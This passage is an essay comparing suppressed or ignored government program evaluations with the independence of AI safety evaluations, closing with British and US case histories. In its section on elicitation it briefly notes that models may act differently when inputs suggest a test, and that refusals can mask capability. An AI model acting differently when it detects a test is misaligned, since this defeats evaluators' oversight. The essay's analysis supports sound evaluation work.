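# What suppressed and ignored program evaluations teach about keeping AI safety evaluations independent

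## What program evaluations and AI safety evaluations have in common

Governments commission program evaluations to find out what public programs achieve, such as whether a job-training course raised earnings or a preschool helped children learn to read. AI safety evaluations test whether an AI model can do dangerous things, whether it behaves as its makers intended and whether its safeguards hold. In both fields, the organization with the most to lose from a bad result often pays for the test, grants access to the thing being tested and has a say over what the public sees. Program evaluators have worked under that arrangement for about sixty years, compared with only a few for AI evaluators, and have left a long record of what happens to unfavorable findings.

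### What a program evaluation measures

US law defines evaluation as a systematic assessment of programs, policies or organizations, "intended to assess their effectiveness and efficiency". Vought (2020), in *Phase 4 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018*, a memorandum from the White House budget office to federal agencies, describes several kinds. The one that matters most here is the impact evaluation, which compares outcomes with a program against outcomes without it. Nobody can observe the same people both ways, so evaluators have to estimate the missing half, which they call the counterfactual. (Audits are a different exercise, and the White House (2025) still treats them separately in its budget instructions to agencies.)

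Suppose 2,000 low-paid workers apply for a training course with 1,000 places, and a lottery decides who gets in. The 1,000 who lose the lottery form the control group. Only chance separates them from the winners, so their later earnings show roughly what the winners would have earned without the course. Before the lottery, both groups earned an average of $16,000 a year. Two years later, the trainees average $21,300 and the control group averages $20,500, so the course's estimated impact is $800 a year. Most of the trainees' $5,300 increase would have happened anyway, perhaps because people tend to apply for training when their earnings are unusually low.

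The $800 estimate is uncertain because another draw of the lottery would have put different people in each group. With a typical spread of earnings (a standard deviation of $15,000), the margin of error is about $1,300. If evaluators could rerun the lottery many times, a range of that width around each estimate would contain the true effect about 95% of the time. The data are consistent with any effect from a loss of $500 to a gain of $2,100. Because that range includes zero, evaluators would call this a null result.

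This kind of null result doesn't show that the course failed, since a gain of $2,000 is still possible. With 10,000 people in each group, the margin of error would shrink to about $400. An estimated gain of $100 would then be bad news for the agency, because it would make any gain much above $500 unlikely.

### What an AI safety evaluation measures

In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) define AI evaluation as hands-on testing of models and systems to find out what they can do, how safe they are and what risks they carry. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from government bodies in nine countries and the European Union, separates several types. Capability evaluations measure how well a model performs certain tasks. Propensity evaluations measure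 how likely it is to behave in certain ways, such as deceiving a user. Safeguard tests are adversarial, meaning the tester tries to get past the measures that stop people from extracting harmful information or actions.

In one common capability test, a model has to find a "flag" that testers have hidden in a target computer system. The AI evaluation most like the job-training trial is the human uplift study, in which some people attempt a task with the model's help and others use existing tools such as internet search. The difference between the two groups' results is an estimate of what the model adds.

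A finding of no effect is unwelcome to the training agency, but an AI developer (the company that builds the model) welcomes a finding of no dangerous capability. Weak tests tend to find nothing, which disappoints the sponsor of a training course but reassures a developer whose model is being tested for hacking skill.

### Who pays, who tests and who reads

The sponsor is whoever commissions an evaluation, pays for it or provides the access it needs. The evaluator carries it out. The audience is everyone who might act on the result. For the training course, that means the head of the agency, the legislators who fund it and the people thinking of enrolling. For an AI model, it means the company staff who decide on its release, governments, customers and the public.

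A government agency that commissions an evaluation of its own program typically writes the contract, holds the participants' records and sees the report first. Vought therefore tells agencies to insulate evaluators from "political and other undue influences". AI companies have, if anything, more control over evaluations of their models. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, observe that the leading companies hold the data, logs and model access that evaluators need. The companies therefore largely control what gets assessed, who tests, who pays, which results are released and how people interpret them. Public funding only partly reduces this control. Taxpayers fund the UK's AI Security Institute, but its staff still need a developer's cooperation to test a model before release.

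AI developers have reasons to invite outside evaluators in and to keep some control over their work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims, add independent methods and supplement a firm's expertise. The main argument for control is security. An *embedded assessment* is an evaluation by outsiders who work inside an AI company with access close to that of its staff. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) lists precautions for this work, such as company-managed devices and activity logs, but also warns that too much developer control over evaluators' access, notes or records could undermine their independence.

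### Where a finding can get lost

An evaluation goes through seven stages between the choice of a question and a decision that uses the answer. For each stage, the table gives one invented example of how an unwelcome finding can be lost.

| Stage | Job-training study | Test of an unreleased AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of question | The agency asks whether trainees liked the course, never whether they earned more | The developer commissions tests of hacking skill and none of deception |
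| Access | The agency won't share the control group's earnings records | Outsiders get only the version that refuses dangerous requests |
| Measurement | The sample is too small to detect a plausible effect | Evaluators have four days and never get the model's best performance |
| Report | The null result moves to an appendix, behind a subgroup that gained | Company reviewers soften the wording of the main finding |
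| Release | The agency holds the report until after the budget vote | The developer refuses permission to publish |
| Interpretation | A press release announces that trainees' earnings rose by $5,300 | The company cites a result for one version as evidence about the next |
| Action | Legislators read the null result and renew the course unchanged | Executives read the warning and launch without further safeguards |

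Losses in the first three rows leave little trace because there is no finding to hide. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to work with outside testers of its safeguards "if we deem that a deployment warrants" such testing, and if good testers are available. A developer with a commitment like this can decline a test without violating it. The reviewers scored that framework at 25% on its provision for third parties to replicate evaluations.

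The access evaluators get can also determine a result in advance. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most outside evaluators get only "black-box" access: they can send a model inputs and read its outputs but can't examine its workings. The UK AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* asks for more, namely a version of the model trained to be helpful but not to refuse, the ability to switch safeguards off, and a way to train the model further. This access matters because a model that refuses to help with a cyberattack may still be capable of helping, and someone may later find a way around the refusal.

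Even with good access, evaluators have to work to bring out a model's real abilities, which they call elicitation. The international network's guide warns that poor elicitation can seriously misestimate those abilities. Evaluators can overestimate them if they tune their methods on the same tasks they then score. Models may also behave differently when something in the input suggests a test.

Thorough testing takes time. The AI Security Institute's early scheme had three tiers: automated tests that take a few days to run, tests with manual work that take one to two weeks, and expert probing that can take several weeks. The institute cautioned against making strong claims based on automated tests alone. A developer that allows five days for testing before a launch therefore rules out the tests most likely to find a problem, perhaps without meaning to.

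Once a report exists, it helps to have exact words for what becomes of its findings:

- A sponsor *suppresses* a finding when it keeps the finding from release on purpose because of its content.
- A *delayed* finding comes out late, possibly after the decision it could have informed.
- A *shelved* finding is finished work that nobody released or acted on, whatever the motive. The official who ordered it may simply have left.
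- A *reframed* finding comes out in a description that leads readers to take it for something milder or different. The $5,300 raise is an example, and it is accurate to the dollar.
- A *discounted* finding reaches the decision-maker, who gives it little weight.

Suppression is the hardest of these to prove because it is the only one that depends on a motive. Discounting can be reasonable, since legislators may value a training course for reasons other than earnings. Careful writing helps most against reframing. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, guidance from the Canadian government, advises evaluators to state why they built a test and which contexts its results apply to. Kalkar and colleagues would tie each finding to the version and use that the evaluators examined.

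### Three sorts of independence

An evaluator can be independent in three ways, which are funding, method, and publication. An evaluator with independent funding doesn't rely on the sponsor's goodwill for money or equipment. Independence of method lets the evaluator choose the tests and the analysis. Independence of publication lets the evaluator release findings without the sponsor's approval, which requires a *publication right*. A sponsor may also hold a narrower power, a *redaction right*, to remove specified information from a report before publication.

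An evaluator can have one of these without the others. Federal evaluation staff have no independence of funding, since the agency employs them, yet Vought recommends policies under which they approve an evaluation's methods and release its findings. A public institute that tests unreleased models could have secure funding and choose its own methods, but be bound by a confidentiality agreement that limits what it can publish.

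Adan and colleagues distinguish control over an evaluation's design from control over the computing power, data, funding and model access it runs on, and they have some evidence that evaluators can hold one without the other. Among twelve African AI evaluation projects from 2022 to 2025, those that controlled the design but not the resources reached at most partial independence. In a joint test of AI agents in 2025, Kenya's AI safety institute built new tasks on fraud and phishing and annotated data in Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the testing, and no document shows Kenya running a model. The European Union's AI Office had the reverse role in the network's joint exercises, running tests that others had designed.

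The sample is only twelve projects, and the researchers could include only those with enough documentation. They also count a philanthropic grant as a resource the evaluator controls, because the funder can't withdraw it at will during the grant period. A stricter judge might object that grants run out and evaluators know who decides on the next one.

Kalkar and colleagues point out that qualified AI evaluators are few and share professional and social circles with the companies' staff. An evaluator whose contract guarantees all three sorts of independence could still be reluctant to embarrass former colleagues.

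### Telling suppression from quality control

Sponsors sometimes have good reasons to hold a report back. Reviewers catch real mistakes, and the law protects participants' privacy. Vought recommends peer review before release and accepts that national security may require agencies to withhold details. Honest objections to a result are especially easy to find in AI. In *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems*, Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) argue that standard AI benchmarks are a poor guide to how systems perform in real use. A developer could raise that objection to many results, welcome or unwelcome.

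One way to judge a sponsor's objection is to ask whether it would have raised the same objection to a favorable result. Suppose the training agency refuses to release the $800 estimate because evaluators lost track of 30% of the sample. That is a serious flaw, but if the agency published a favorable study of its apprenticeship scheme last year with 35% of the sample missing, the flaw is probably not why it is withholding the estimate.

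Nobody can observe how a sponsor would have responded to a result that didn't occur, so in practice the test needs substitutes, and standards that the parties wrote down beforehand are probably the best. Vought advises evaluators to specify their methods in advance and, where possible, to post them publicly, for example in a *registry* (a public list where evaluations are entered when they begin, so that outsiders can notice missing results). This helps ensure that evaluators report their findings, whether favorable, unfavorable or neutral. The AI Security Institute drafts its report before it starts work on the model, including the kinds of headline statement it expects to make. An objection is more believable if it is based on a rule in such a plan than if its grounds first appear after the result.

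The remedy a sponsor asks for is also informative, because an agency worried about quality can request a caveat or a fresh analysis without suppressing the report. Some federal agencies let stakeholders who still disagree publish a statement of difference alongside the report.

The test gives the wrong answer in some cases. If ten earlier trials of a course found gains and an eleventh finds none, the eleventh deserves extra checking, and a sponsor who asks for it isn't necessarily hiding anything, though it would be fair to ask for a deadline for the checking. Hazardous information is a harder case. A report that a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen may contain dangerous detail, while a report that it can't will contain much less. A developer who redacts only the first report fails the test but may still be acting properly. The developer can remove the recipe but should leave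 in the conclusion that the model was able to supply one. Kalkar and colleagues similarly argue that protections for confidential information should not give companies the discretion to suppress material findings.

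## Theories of why sponsors hide results and how results get used

Most theories of why sponsors hide results start from the promises sponsors make about their programs, and don't assume that sponsors are dishonest. An official who wants money for a job-training course has to persuade legislators that it will work, usually before anyone knows whether it does. If an evaluation then finds that it doesn't, the result can embarrass the official, even if the course was reasonable to try.

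### Officials who can't afford to find out

Campbell's *Reforms as Experiments* (1969) gives the classic version of this argument. Reformers advocate their reforms as though success were certain, but large improvements are hard to achieve with the means they usually get. Results therefore tend to fall short, so administrators prefer evaluations whose outcomes they can control. They also worry that the records evaluators need could expose them to critics as inefficient or dishonest.

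Campbell calls officials who have staked their reputations on a reform "trapped administrators", and gives them tongue-in-cheek advice on getting good results. They can collect testimonials from grateful participants. They can compare people who finished a course with people who dropped out, since the finishers are probably more determined and have more stable families. For job training, they may also need to exclude people who dropped out because they had found a job. They can also start a program when things are unusually bad. Connecticut cracked down on speeding after a record number of road deaths in 1955. Deaths fell from 324 to 284 the next year, and the governor credited the crackdown with saving 40 lives. Campbell thinks it did some good, but deaths tend to fall after an exceptionally bad year whatever the government does.

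"Experimental administrators", by contrast, base their case on the importance of the problem. They promise to try one policy for, say, five years and to switch to another if nothing improves, so a bad result doesn't threaten their jobs. Campbell would also stop evaluations of individual administrators, because he expects people who feel threatened to sabotage the measurements.

The weakness in Campbell's argument is that candid officials have to compete for money with officials who promise success. He wants researchers to help create a public demand for honest evaluation, which is more a hope than a plan. He also offers thin evidence that officials try to suppress findings, citing "recurrent anecdotes". Still, the distinction is useful for AI. A developer that has told investors its next model will be safe and on time is trapped, while one that has announced which test results would delay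 the launch has left itself room to delay.

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's 1972 essay "The Self-Evaluating Organization" considers whether an organization could avoid the trap by making evaluation part of everyone's job. Members of his ideal organization would keep asking whether its activities served its objectives, and would change the ones that didn't. But organizations are built around particular programs and the people they serve, so constant evaluation threatens the commitments that hold them together. Leaders can separate the evaluators from the administrators, but then the lower levels bear the burden of change and have good reason to resist it. According to *Towards the self evaluating organization* (Boyne, Gould-Williams and colleagues, 2004), Wildavsky starts out in favor of extensive evaluation and ends up recommending a little more rather than a little less.

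Wildavsky based his theory on general reasoning about organizations and didn't test it. Boyne and colleagues tested it three decades later with a statistical model of six factors, which explained 46% of the variation in self-evaluation among public organizations. Organizations evaluated themselves more when leaders supported it and employees took part, and less when many sub-units were evaluating at once. Managers can influence all of these, but an organization can evaluate itself a great deal and still withhold the bad results.

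### Advocates who would rather not test

Campbell's trapped administrators already run a program, whereas Pritchett (2002), in *It pays to be ignorant*, asks why a program's advocates might avoid a rigorous test from the start. The paper models advocates as public-sector entrepreneurs who want as much funding as possible for their cause. They have to win over core supporters, who will back the program even if its effects are small; the general public, which pays for the program and wants somewhat larger effects; and hard-headed experts, who want large effects and a randomized trial to prove them.

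Suppose (with invented numbers) that the public will fund a training course only if it raises earnings by at least $1,500 a year. After a well-publicized pilot, people believe the gain is $3,000, but the course's advocate privately guesses $800. A trial would probably produce an estimate near $800 and lose the public's support, so the advocate does better to spend the money on more publicity. If the private guess were $4,000, a trial would be a good investment because it would win over the experts as well. Advocates therefore tend to test very effective programs and promote middling ones instead of testing them. The model also predicts that advocates will keep quiet about rival programs' bad results, since an advocate who leaks them can expect the same treatment.

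This theory assumes that advocates want the freedom to run their own program as they choose, but a sponsor might instead want to constrain someone else. *Learning to constrain* (Corduneanu-Huci, Dorsch and Maarek, 2017) argues that governments likely to lose power have a stronger incentive to run randomized trials, because the results limit what their successors can do.

Pritchett's later work raises another difficulty. *The Debate about RCTs in Development is Over* (Pritchett, 2018) argues that knowledge from randomized trials has "no special traction on political decision making", and that governments often fund things they know aren't cost-effective. But if trial results hardly affect decisions, advocates have little to fear from them. The two positions are compatible if bad results harm a program more than good results help it, or if trials matter mainly to a few technically minded funders,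 but neither paper shows that either condition holds.

AI developers are probably more tempted to test weakly than not to test at all, because a weak test is likely to produce favorable results.

### When silence gives a bad result away

So sponsors often have a motive to keep quiet, but whether silence helps them depends on what the audience concludes from it. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately showed that, under some conditions, hiding a bad result doesn't work.

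Suppose everyone knows that a sponsor has a result. The result is between 0 (terrible) and 1 (excellent), with every value equally likely. The sponsor can publish it or stay silent, but can't lie about it.

1. Before hearing anything, the audience expects 0.5. A sponsor with a result above 0.5 publishes, to avoid being mistaken for average.
2. Silence now means that the result is below 0.5, so the audience's estimate for a silent sponsor falls to 0.25.
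3. A sponsor with a result of 0.4 now gains by publishing, as does everyone else above 0.25. The estimate for silent sponsors falls to 0.125.
4. The same reasoning repeats until only a sponsor with a result of 0 has nothing to gain from publishing.

Economists call this unraveling. Campbell doesn't use the theory, but he gives an example that fits it. US governments have published cost-of-living and unemployment figures that embarrassed them. Everyone knows these figures exist, so a missing one would itself be news.

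In 1985 Ronald Dye considered an audience that doesn't know whether a sponsor has a result. A silent sponsor may have nothing to publish, so the audience can't tell which silent sponsors are hiding something.

To see how much it protects them, let p be the probability that an evaluation exists. Suppose that sponsors hide results below some cutoff t and publish the rest. Silence can come about in two ways:

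- With probability 1 − p there is no evaluation. The audience's best estimate for these programs is 0.5.
- With probability p × t there is an evaluation with a result below t. These results average t/2.

The audience can't tell these cases apart, so its estimate after silence is their weighted average:

[(1 − p) × 1/2 + p × t × t/2] ÷ [(1 − p) + p × t]

A sponsor whose result is exactly t must do equally well by publishing or staying silent. (Otherwise the cutoff would be somewhere else.) The weighted average therefore has to equal t, and rearranging gives a quadratic equation:

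p × t² + 2(1 − p) × t − (1 − p) = 0

Its positive solution is t = [√(1 − p) − (1 − p)] ÷ p. Now write s for √(1 − p). The numerator becomes s(1 − s) and the denominator becomes (1 − s)(1 + s), which leaves

t = s/(1 + s)

Because every result is equally likely, t is also the share of existing results that sponsors hide. The overall probability of silence equals s, and in a fraction 1 − s of those silences the sponsor is hiding a result.

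| Probability that an evaluation exists | Share of existing results that sponsors hide | Share of silences with a hidden result behind them |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 49% | 5% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 29% |
| 0.9 | 24% | 68% |
| 0.99 | 9% | 90% |

Even when the audience is 99% sure that an evaluation exists, the remaining 1% of doubt lets sponsors hide the worst 9% of results, which are probably the ones the public most needs to see.

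The model assumes that the audience knows p and draws the right conclusion from silence. This seems to me the most doubtful assumption. If people read nothing into silence and still expect 0.5, sponsors hide the bottom half of their results even when everyone knows an evaluation took place.

The model also assumes that sponsors can't misdescribe what they publish, but a sponsor can often reframe a bad result instead of hiding it. Finally, it assumes that publishing has no drawbacks. An AI developer might withhold a report because it contains hazardous details, so its silence could have an innocent explanation even if everyone knows about the test. Publishing a short statement of the conclusion, without the details, would mostly remove that excuse.

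### What a registry would change

A registry helps in this model even if it doesn't force anyone to publish, because the audience learns from it that a result should exist. When p is 0.5, sponsors hide 41% of results without a registry. If a registry lists 90% of evaluations when they begin and misses the other 10% at random, unraveling applies to the listed evaluations, so sponsors publish essentially all of them. When a program has no entry, the chance that it has an unlisted evaluation is about 9% (0.05 out of 0.55), and sponsors hide 49% of the unlisted results. In total, about 5% of results stay hidden.

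That calculation is optimistic. Sponsors who register after they know the results will leave out the bad ones, and even those who register earlier may skip the evaluations they expect to dislike.

The calculation also assumes that every registered evaluation finishes, but some stop early for honest reasons, such as losing funding or participants. If this happens to one in ten, and outsiders can't tell which, p for a registered evaluation is 0.9 and sponsors can again hide 24% of the finished results. A registry should therefore require a dated explanation whenever an evaluation stops. The same doubt arises in AI testing when a sponsor has a *silent exit*, the option to leave an evaluation before publication without anyone being told. How well registries work with real sponsors and audiences is a question for experiments.

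### Why published findings get ignored

People may not act on an evaluation even after it is published. The sociologist Carol Weiss spent decades studying how evaluations get used. In a 1973 passage reprinted in BCcampus' *Context Matters*, Weiss describes how politics enters evaluation. Politicians create and fund the programs, and they weigh evaluators' reports against everything else that matters to them. Evaluation is also political in itself, because it treats some programs as open to question and leaves others alone.

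Weiss, in *Evaluation for Decisions*, a 1987 speech to American evaluators, blames some of their disappointment on a false picture of government. Many people with different interests usually share a decision, but evaluators imagine a single decision-maker who reads the report and acts on it. No study answers all the questions these people have about costs, opponents and alternatives. Many decisions also aren't deliberate. People in different offices take small steps that close off options, until the organization has a policy that nobody formally chose. And staff and clients are often comfortable with the program as it is. A finding can go unused for any of these reasons without anyone acting in bad faith.

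### Use and misuse

Researchers have long disagreed about what counts as using an evaluation. *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use* (Alkin and King, 2016) traces the standard categories to work in the 1970s. A training agency that redesigns a course because of a null result is making *instrumental use* of the evaluation. If the agency leaves the course alone but its director begins to doubt that short courses can raise earnings, that is *conceptual use*.

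An agency makes *symbolic use* of an evaluation when it announces one to show that it is doing something while it puts off real action, or when it cites a study to defend a decision it made for other reasons. The line between symbolic and conceptual use is blurry. A director uses a study conceptually when it confirms an opinion the director already holds, and symbolically once the director shows it to a legislative committee.

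Weiss and two colleagues added *imposed use* in 2005, after studying what schools did with evaluations of the drug-education program D.A.R.E. Patton's *MISUSE* describes this as people with authority requiring those below them to act on evaluation results. For example, a federal agency may fund only curricula on an approved list, and some school districts felt forced to drop a popular program that wasn't on it. Imposed use can make local enthusiasts act on an unwelcome finding without persuading them. But it makes the quality of the list very important and encourages people to aim for the rating. Patton describes program directors facing a federal review who only want to know how to raise their score.

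Marvin Alkin, whose work Patton reviews, distinguishes non-use, which concerns how much people use an evaluation, from misuse, which concerns how properly they use it. On this view, officials are right to ignore a bad study. Overlooking a good one is non-use, but deliberately ignoring it, rewording it or quoting it selectively is misuse. Reframing is therefore usually misuse, while discounting may or may not be. Alkin conceded that "one person's misuse is another's sensible administrative practice." These judgments depend on an official's intentions and the study's quality, both of which are easy to dispute.

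The categories also affect how pessimistic one should be. In 1987 Weiss and Patton argued heatedly about how often people used evaluations. According to Alkin and King, Weiss looked for cases where the evaluation was the only or overriding reason for a decision, while Patton had a looser standard. Weiss had also worked mostly with Congress and large agencies, and Patton with smaller local programs where fewer people had a say. A company's decision to release an AI model may be closer to Patton's setting, because a few executives can make it. If so, a finding could quickly affect the decision, provided those executives want to hear it.

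### Findings that change minds slowly

Weiss argued that evaluation was worthwhile even though one study rarely changes the program it examined. Ideas from many studies spread through legislators' aides, expert commissions, reporters, interest groups and specialists who follow an issue for years. Officials gradually change their views about which problems matter and what kinds of program tend to work, often without reading any of the research. Weiss called this process "enlightenment". Press coverage is especially useful because officials know that their rivals have seen the same story.

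The evidence for the enlightenment theory is suggestive. Case studies tend to find that general ideas from research shaped later policy, and officials report that research influences them. But Weiss notes that officials look rational when they cite research, so they may exaggerate its influence. The theory is also hard to disprove, because the effects it predicts are diffuse and may arrive many years later.

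Weiss also had doubts about whether the process improves policy. AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, a summary of her 1979 paper, lists several. Wrong generalizations can spread along with correct ones, and sensational results can crowd out important ones. When enough research is in circulation, advocates of almost any policy can find some that supports it.

Time is a bigger problem for AI. Weiss suggested that decision-makers might need five or ten years, or more, to respond to an accumulation of consistent evidence. That may be soon enough to improve the next generation of training courses, but a developer will probably have replaced an AI model several times by then. Enlightenment also depends on publication. Reporters and rivals can keep bringing up a public finding that was discounted until someone listens, but they can't bring up a suppressed finding they have never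 heard of.

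## Case histories of evaluations that were withheld or delayed

The public eventually saw the results of six contested evaluations from Britain and the United States, though often late and in two cases first through a leak. The sponsors' motives are mostly inferred, but the dates, numbers and official explanations are on record, and readers can check them against one another.

### Troubled Families

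After riots in parts of England in August 2011, Prime Minister David Cameron promised to "turn around" the country's 120,000 most troubled families by 2015. The government set aside £448 million and offered councils up to £4,000 per family. Councils got part of the money when they enrolled a family and the rest when the family met targets for school attendance, crime and antisocial behavior, or when an adult in the family moved off benefits into steady work.

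Councils certified their own results, subject to spot checks. In June 2015 the department in charge announced that councils had turned around 116,654 of 117,910 families, or 98.9%. In March 2015 it had put the savings to taxpayers at £1.2 billion. According to the National Audit Office's *The Troubled Families programme* (2016), officials calculated the savings by applying the average saving in seven councils to every family. They didn't subtract what the program cost or estimate what public services would have saved without it.

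The department had also commissioned an impact study that did have a comparison group. Bewley, George and colleagues (2016), in *National Evaluation of the Troubled Families Programme*, linked records from 56 councils, covering about a quarter of the 120,000 families, to national data on benefits, jobs, schooling and crime. They then matched participants with people who had similar records but whose families had narrowly missed qualifying.

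A year after joining, 46.3% of adults in the program were claiming out-of-work benefits, compared with 46.5% of the matched group, and 38.0% had jobs, compared with 39.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. This null result is much more informative than the one from the invented training course because the sample was much larger. The margin of error on benefit claims is consistent with a fall of about two percentage points, but not with anything like the transformation ministers had announced. Many families in the program did improve, but similar families outside it improved about as much, and a separate survey-based study came to the same conclusion.

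The department first expected findings on the Troubled Families programme in early 2014, and later planned to publish in late 2015. It had interim results by the late summer of 2015. In August 2016 the BBC's *Newsnight* obtained a draft, and an official told the show that the department was holding it back because of its findings. The department denied this and said that no final report existed yet (May, 2016, *Leaked report casts doubt on Troubled Families programme*). A committee of MPs announced an inquiry in September and on October 5 asked for the reports. The department released all 765 pages at 6:15 p.m. on October 17, less than 48 hours before the committee's hearing.

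At that hearing, recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Oral evidence* (2016), the department's top civil servant, Melanie Dawes, said that nobody had stopped the report and that the work wasn't finished. The department's analysts had objected to the data from three councils and to how the researchers treated missing records. They brought in Anna Vignoles, a Cambridge academic, to check the work. Vignoles stressed that the study had failed to show an effect attributable to the program, which is different from showing that there was none. Louise Casey, who had run the program, told the MPs that suppression would have been pointless because the researchers could go to the press. She also complained that when they did, they left out the caveats.

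The data had real problems, which Bewley and colleagues describe at length. They write that their results alone aren't conclusive evidence that the program had no impact. But a year of checking changed the conclusion very little. According to the leaked draft, the program "did not have a measurable impact" in the period studied. In the final version, the researchers were "unable to find consistent evidence" of a significant or systematic impact.

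The department had also been much less careful with good news. It published the £1.2 billion figure although five of the seven councils behind it had supplied only samples of families, which may not have been typical. A sponsor that worried equally about all weak data would have held that figure back too. Portes (2016), in *The Troubled Families Programme*, adds that the government had itself to blame for the poor data, because it had launched a national program without a pilot. (Portes is one of the impact study's four authors, so hardly a neutral party.)

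The delay was probably due partly to data problems and partly to reluctance. The BBC's *Some big lessons from Troubled Families* argues that the leak triggered the inquiry and that the inquiry seems to have forced publication. Casey may still have been right about the general approach. A later evaluation of the second phase, which began in 2015, found that children in the program were 32% less likely to be in care two years after joining, but officials couldn't have known that when they were withholding the first result.

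### The prison sex offender program

The Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme was a group therapy course in the prisons of England and Wales. *Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) compared prisoners who took the course with prisoners who hadn't, adjusting for differences in their recorded characteristics, needs and risk factors. Of those who completed the course, 10% committed at least one further sexual offense, compared with 8% of the others. For offenses involving indecent images of children, the rates were 4.4% and 2.9%. According to AOL's *Sex offenders on group treatment programme 'more likely to reoffend'* (2017), the researchers suggested that offenders in group sessions might swap contacts or come to see their behavior as normal.

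The men were not randomly assigned to the course, so some of the gap may come from differences the records missed. If staff tended to steer more dangerous men onto the course, it would look harmful even if it had no effect. Peter Dawson, who directed the charity Prison Reform Trust, pointed out in its *PRT comment* (2017) that the rise was two percentage points over eight years, and said it didn't mean that a whole group of people had become more dangerous. That seems right, but it is more a defense of the prisoners than of the course, which was supposed to lower the rate.

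The ministry had results on the program's effectiveness by February 2012, when Kathryn Hopkins, then one of its senior researchers, presented them, according to Solicitors Journal's *Does prison still work?*. In 2015 officials approved a replacement course and made interim changes to the old one. None of this became public until the ministry published its evaluation on June 30, 2017, although the *Daily Mail* had already previewed the findings.

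Parallel Parliament's *Question to the Ministry of Justice* reproduces the ministry's reply to a parliamentary question. The ministry said that ministers had learned of the results and the planned response in February 2017, and that it had published shortly after the pre-election period, when British governments by convention avoid announcements that might affect the vote. The convention explains only part of the delay, because the prime minister didn't call the election until April 18, about two months after ministers learned of the results. Officials may also have wanted the new course ready first, so that prisons wouldn't be left with nothing to offer. That would be a sensible reason for a delay of months, but it is harder to use it to explain a delay going back to 2012.

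The ministry responded to the finding by changing the course and then replacing it, which is more than most sponsors do with a bad result. But people outside the ministry needed the finding too. The Detail's *Sex offender programme linked to reoffending is withdrawn from Northern Ireland prisons* revealed that Northern Ireland's prisons had been running the same course. If an AI developer quietly replaced a faulty safeguard, any company that had copied the safeguard would be in a similar position.

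### The anti-drug advertising campaign

Between 1998 and 2004 the US Congress gave the White House drug policy office more than $1.2 billion for the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. The research company Westat and the Annenberg School for Communication evaluated the campaign using repeated national surveys of young people and their parents. The advertisements ran nationwide, which left no unexposed control group, so the evaluators compared young people who had seen more of the campaign with those who had seen less.

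The evaluators finished in 2005 and found no evidence that the campaign reduced drug use. In one round of the survey, young people with more exposure to the campaign were more likely to start using marijuana. For some groups, including girls and children aged 12½ to 13, this was true over the whole campaign. Exposure made no difference to whether existing users quit.

The drug policy office wasn't giving Congress these results, according to Kingsbury, an official at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. Kingsbury told Youth Today that the office changed its approach as it became clearer that the evaluation wouldn't show that the advertisements worked. The office began citing other surveys, in which drug use was falling, as evidence that the campaign worked. This is the same mistake as crediting a training course with its trainees' entire $5,300 raise.

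The office could reasonably have objected that teenagers who are already curious about drugs may pay more attention to advertisements about them, which alone could produce a link between exposure and first use. But a national trend is even weaker evidence about the campaign, because it doesn't distinguish between people who saw the advertisements and people who didn't. If the office thought Westat's comparison was too crude to count against the campaign, it shouldn't have used the national trend as evidence that the campaign worked.

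Congress got the result out through its own auditor, the GAO. In 2004 the Senate Appropriations Committee told the GAO to review the integrity of Westat's work. The review could have discredited the evaluators, but GAO's *ONDCP Media Campaign* (2006) explained how Westat had given its findings credible support. The auditors also put the finding in the report's subtitle, which says that the contractor's evaluation "Did Not Find that the Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign Was Effective".

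### Head Start

Head Start is the federal preschool program for children from low-income families. In 2002, evaluators randomly chose which of nearly 5,000 three- and four-year-olds applying at 84 local agencies would get access. In *Third Grade Follow-up to the Head Start Impact Study*, Puma, Bell and colleagues (2012) reported that the program had improved the children's experience of preschool but had "few impacts" on their thinking skills, language, behavior or health from kindergarten through the end of third grade.

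The evaluators finished collecting data in 2008. The report is dated October 2012, and the department released it on December 21, the Friday before Christmas. Burke and Muhlhausen (2013), in *Head Start Impact Evaluation Report Finally Released*, complained that the finished report had sat in the department for two months. The John Locke Foundation questioned the choice of that Friday for an important report and suggested that the disappointing results had something to do with it. Both critiques come from conservative think tanks that are skeptical of federal spending.

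The evidence for suppression is weak. Analysis and review may have taken up much of the four years, and the date on the cover doesn't prove that the report was ready that day. The two months after October included a presidential election, which could have made officials cautious just as easily as deceptive. The department does not appear to have explained the delay publicly, so the main evidence of a motive is the release date, the last Friday before Christmas. Agencies sometimes release bad news then to avoid attention, but they also rush to finish work before a holiday.

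The department also published the result in plain words, under its own name. Congress had ordered the study, so withholding it permanently would have been difficult. The finding was delayed, but nothing on record shows that anyone suppressed it.

### The refugee report

In 2017, officials disliked a favorable result. In March of that year, President Donald Trump ordered a report on the long-term costs of admitting refugees, with recommendations for reducing them. By late July, staff at the Department of Health and Human Services had a 55-page draft. They used no control group. They added up the taxes that refugees paid to all levels of government from 2005 to 2014 and subtracted what governments spent on them.

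Refugees paid $269.1 billion in taxes, and spending on them was about $206 billion, for a net gain of $63.0 billion. The Asylumist's *Trump Administration Lies About the Economic Impact of Refugees* (2017) notes that the gain fell to $16.9 billion when the staff also counted refugees' family members.

White House officials rejected the draft. The final version was three pages long and left out the taxes. It put the cost of the department's major programs at $3,300 per refugee per year, a figure quoted in Mother Jones' *The Trump Administration Didn't Like a Report* (2017). The longer draft became public because *The New York Times* obtained it that September. Accounts differ on whether it had reached the White House. The *Times* story, which BusinessMirror carried as *Trump administration rejects study on positive impact of refugees*, says the research never got there. VICE News' *Leaked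 report contradicts Trump's claim about the cost of refugees* says the department delivered a draft to the White House in early September.

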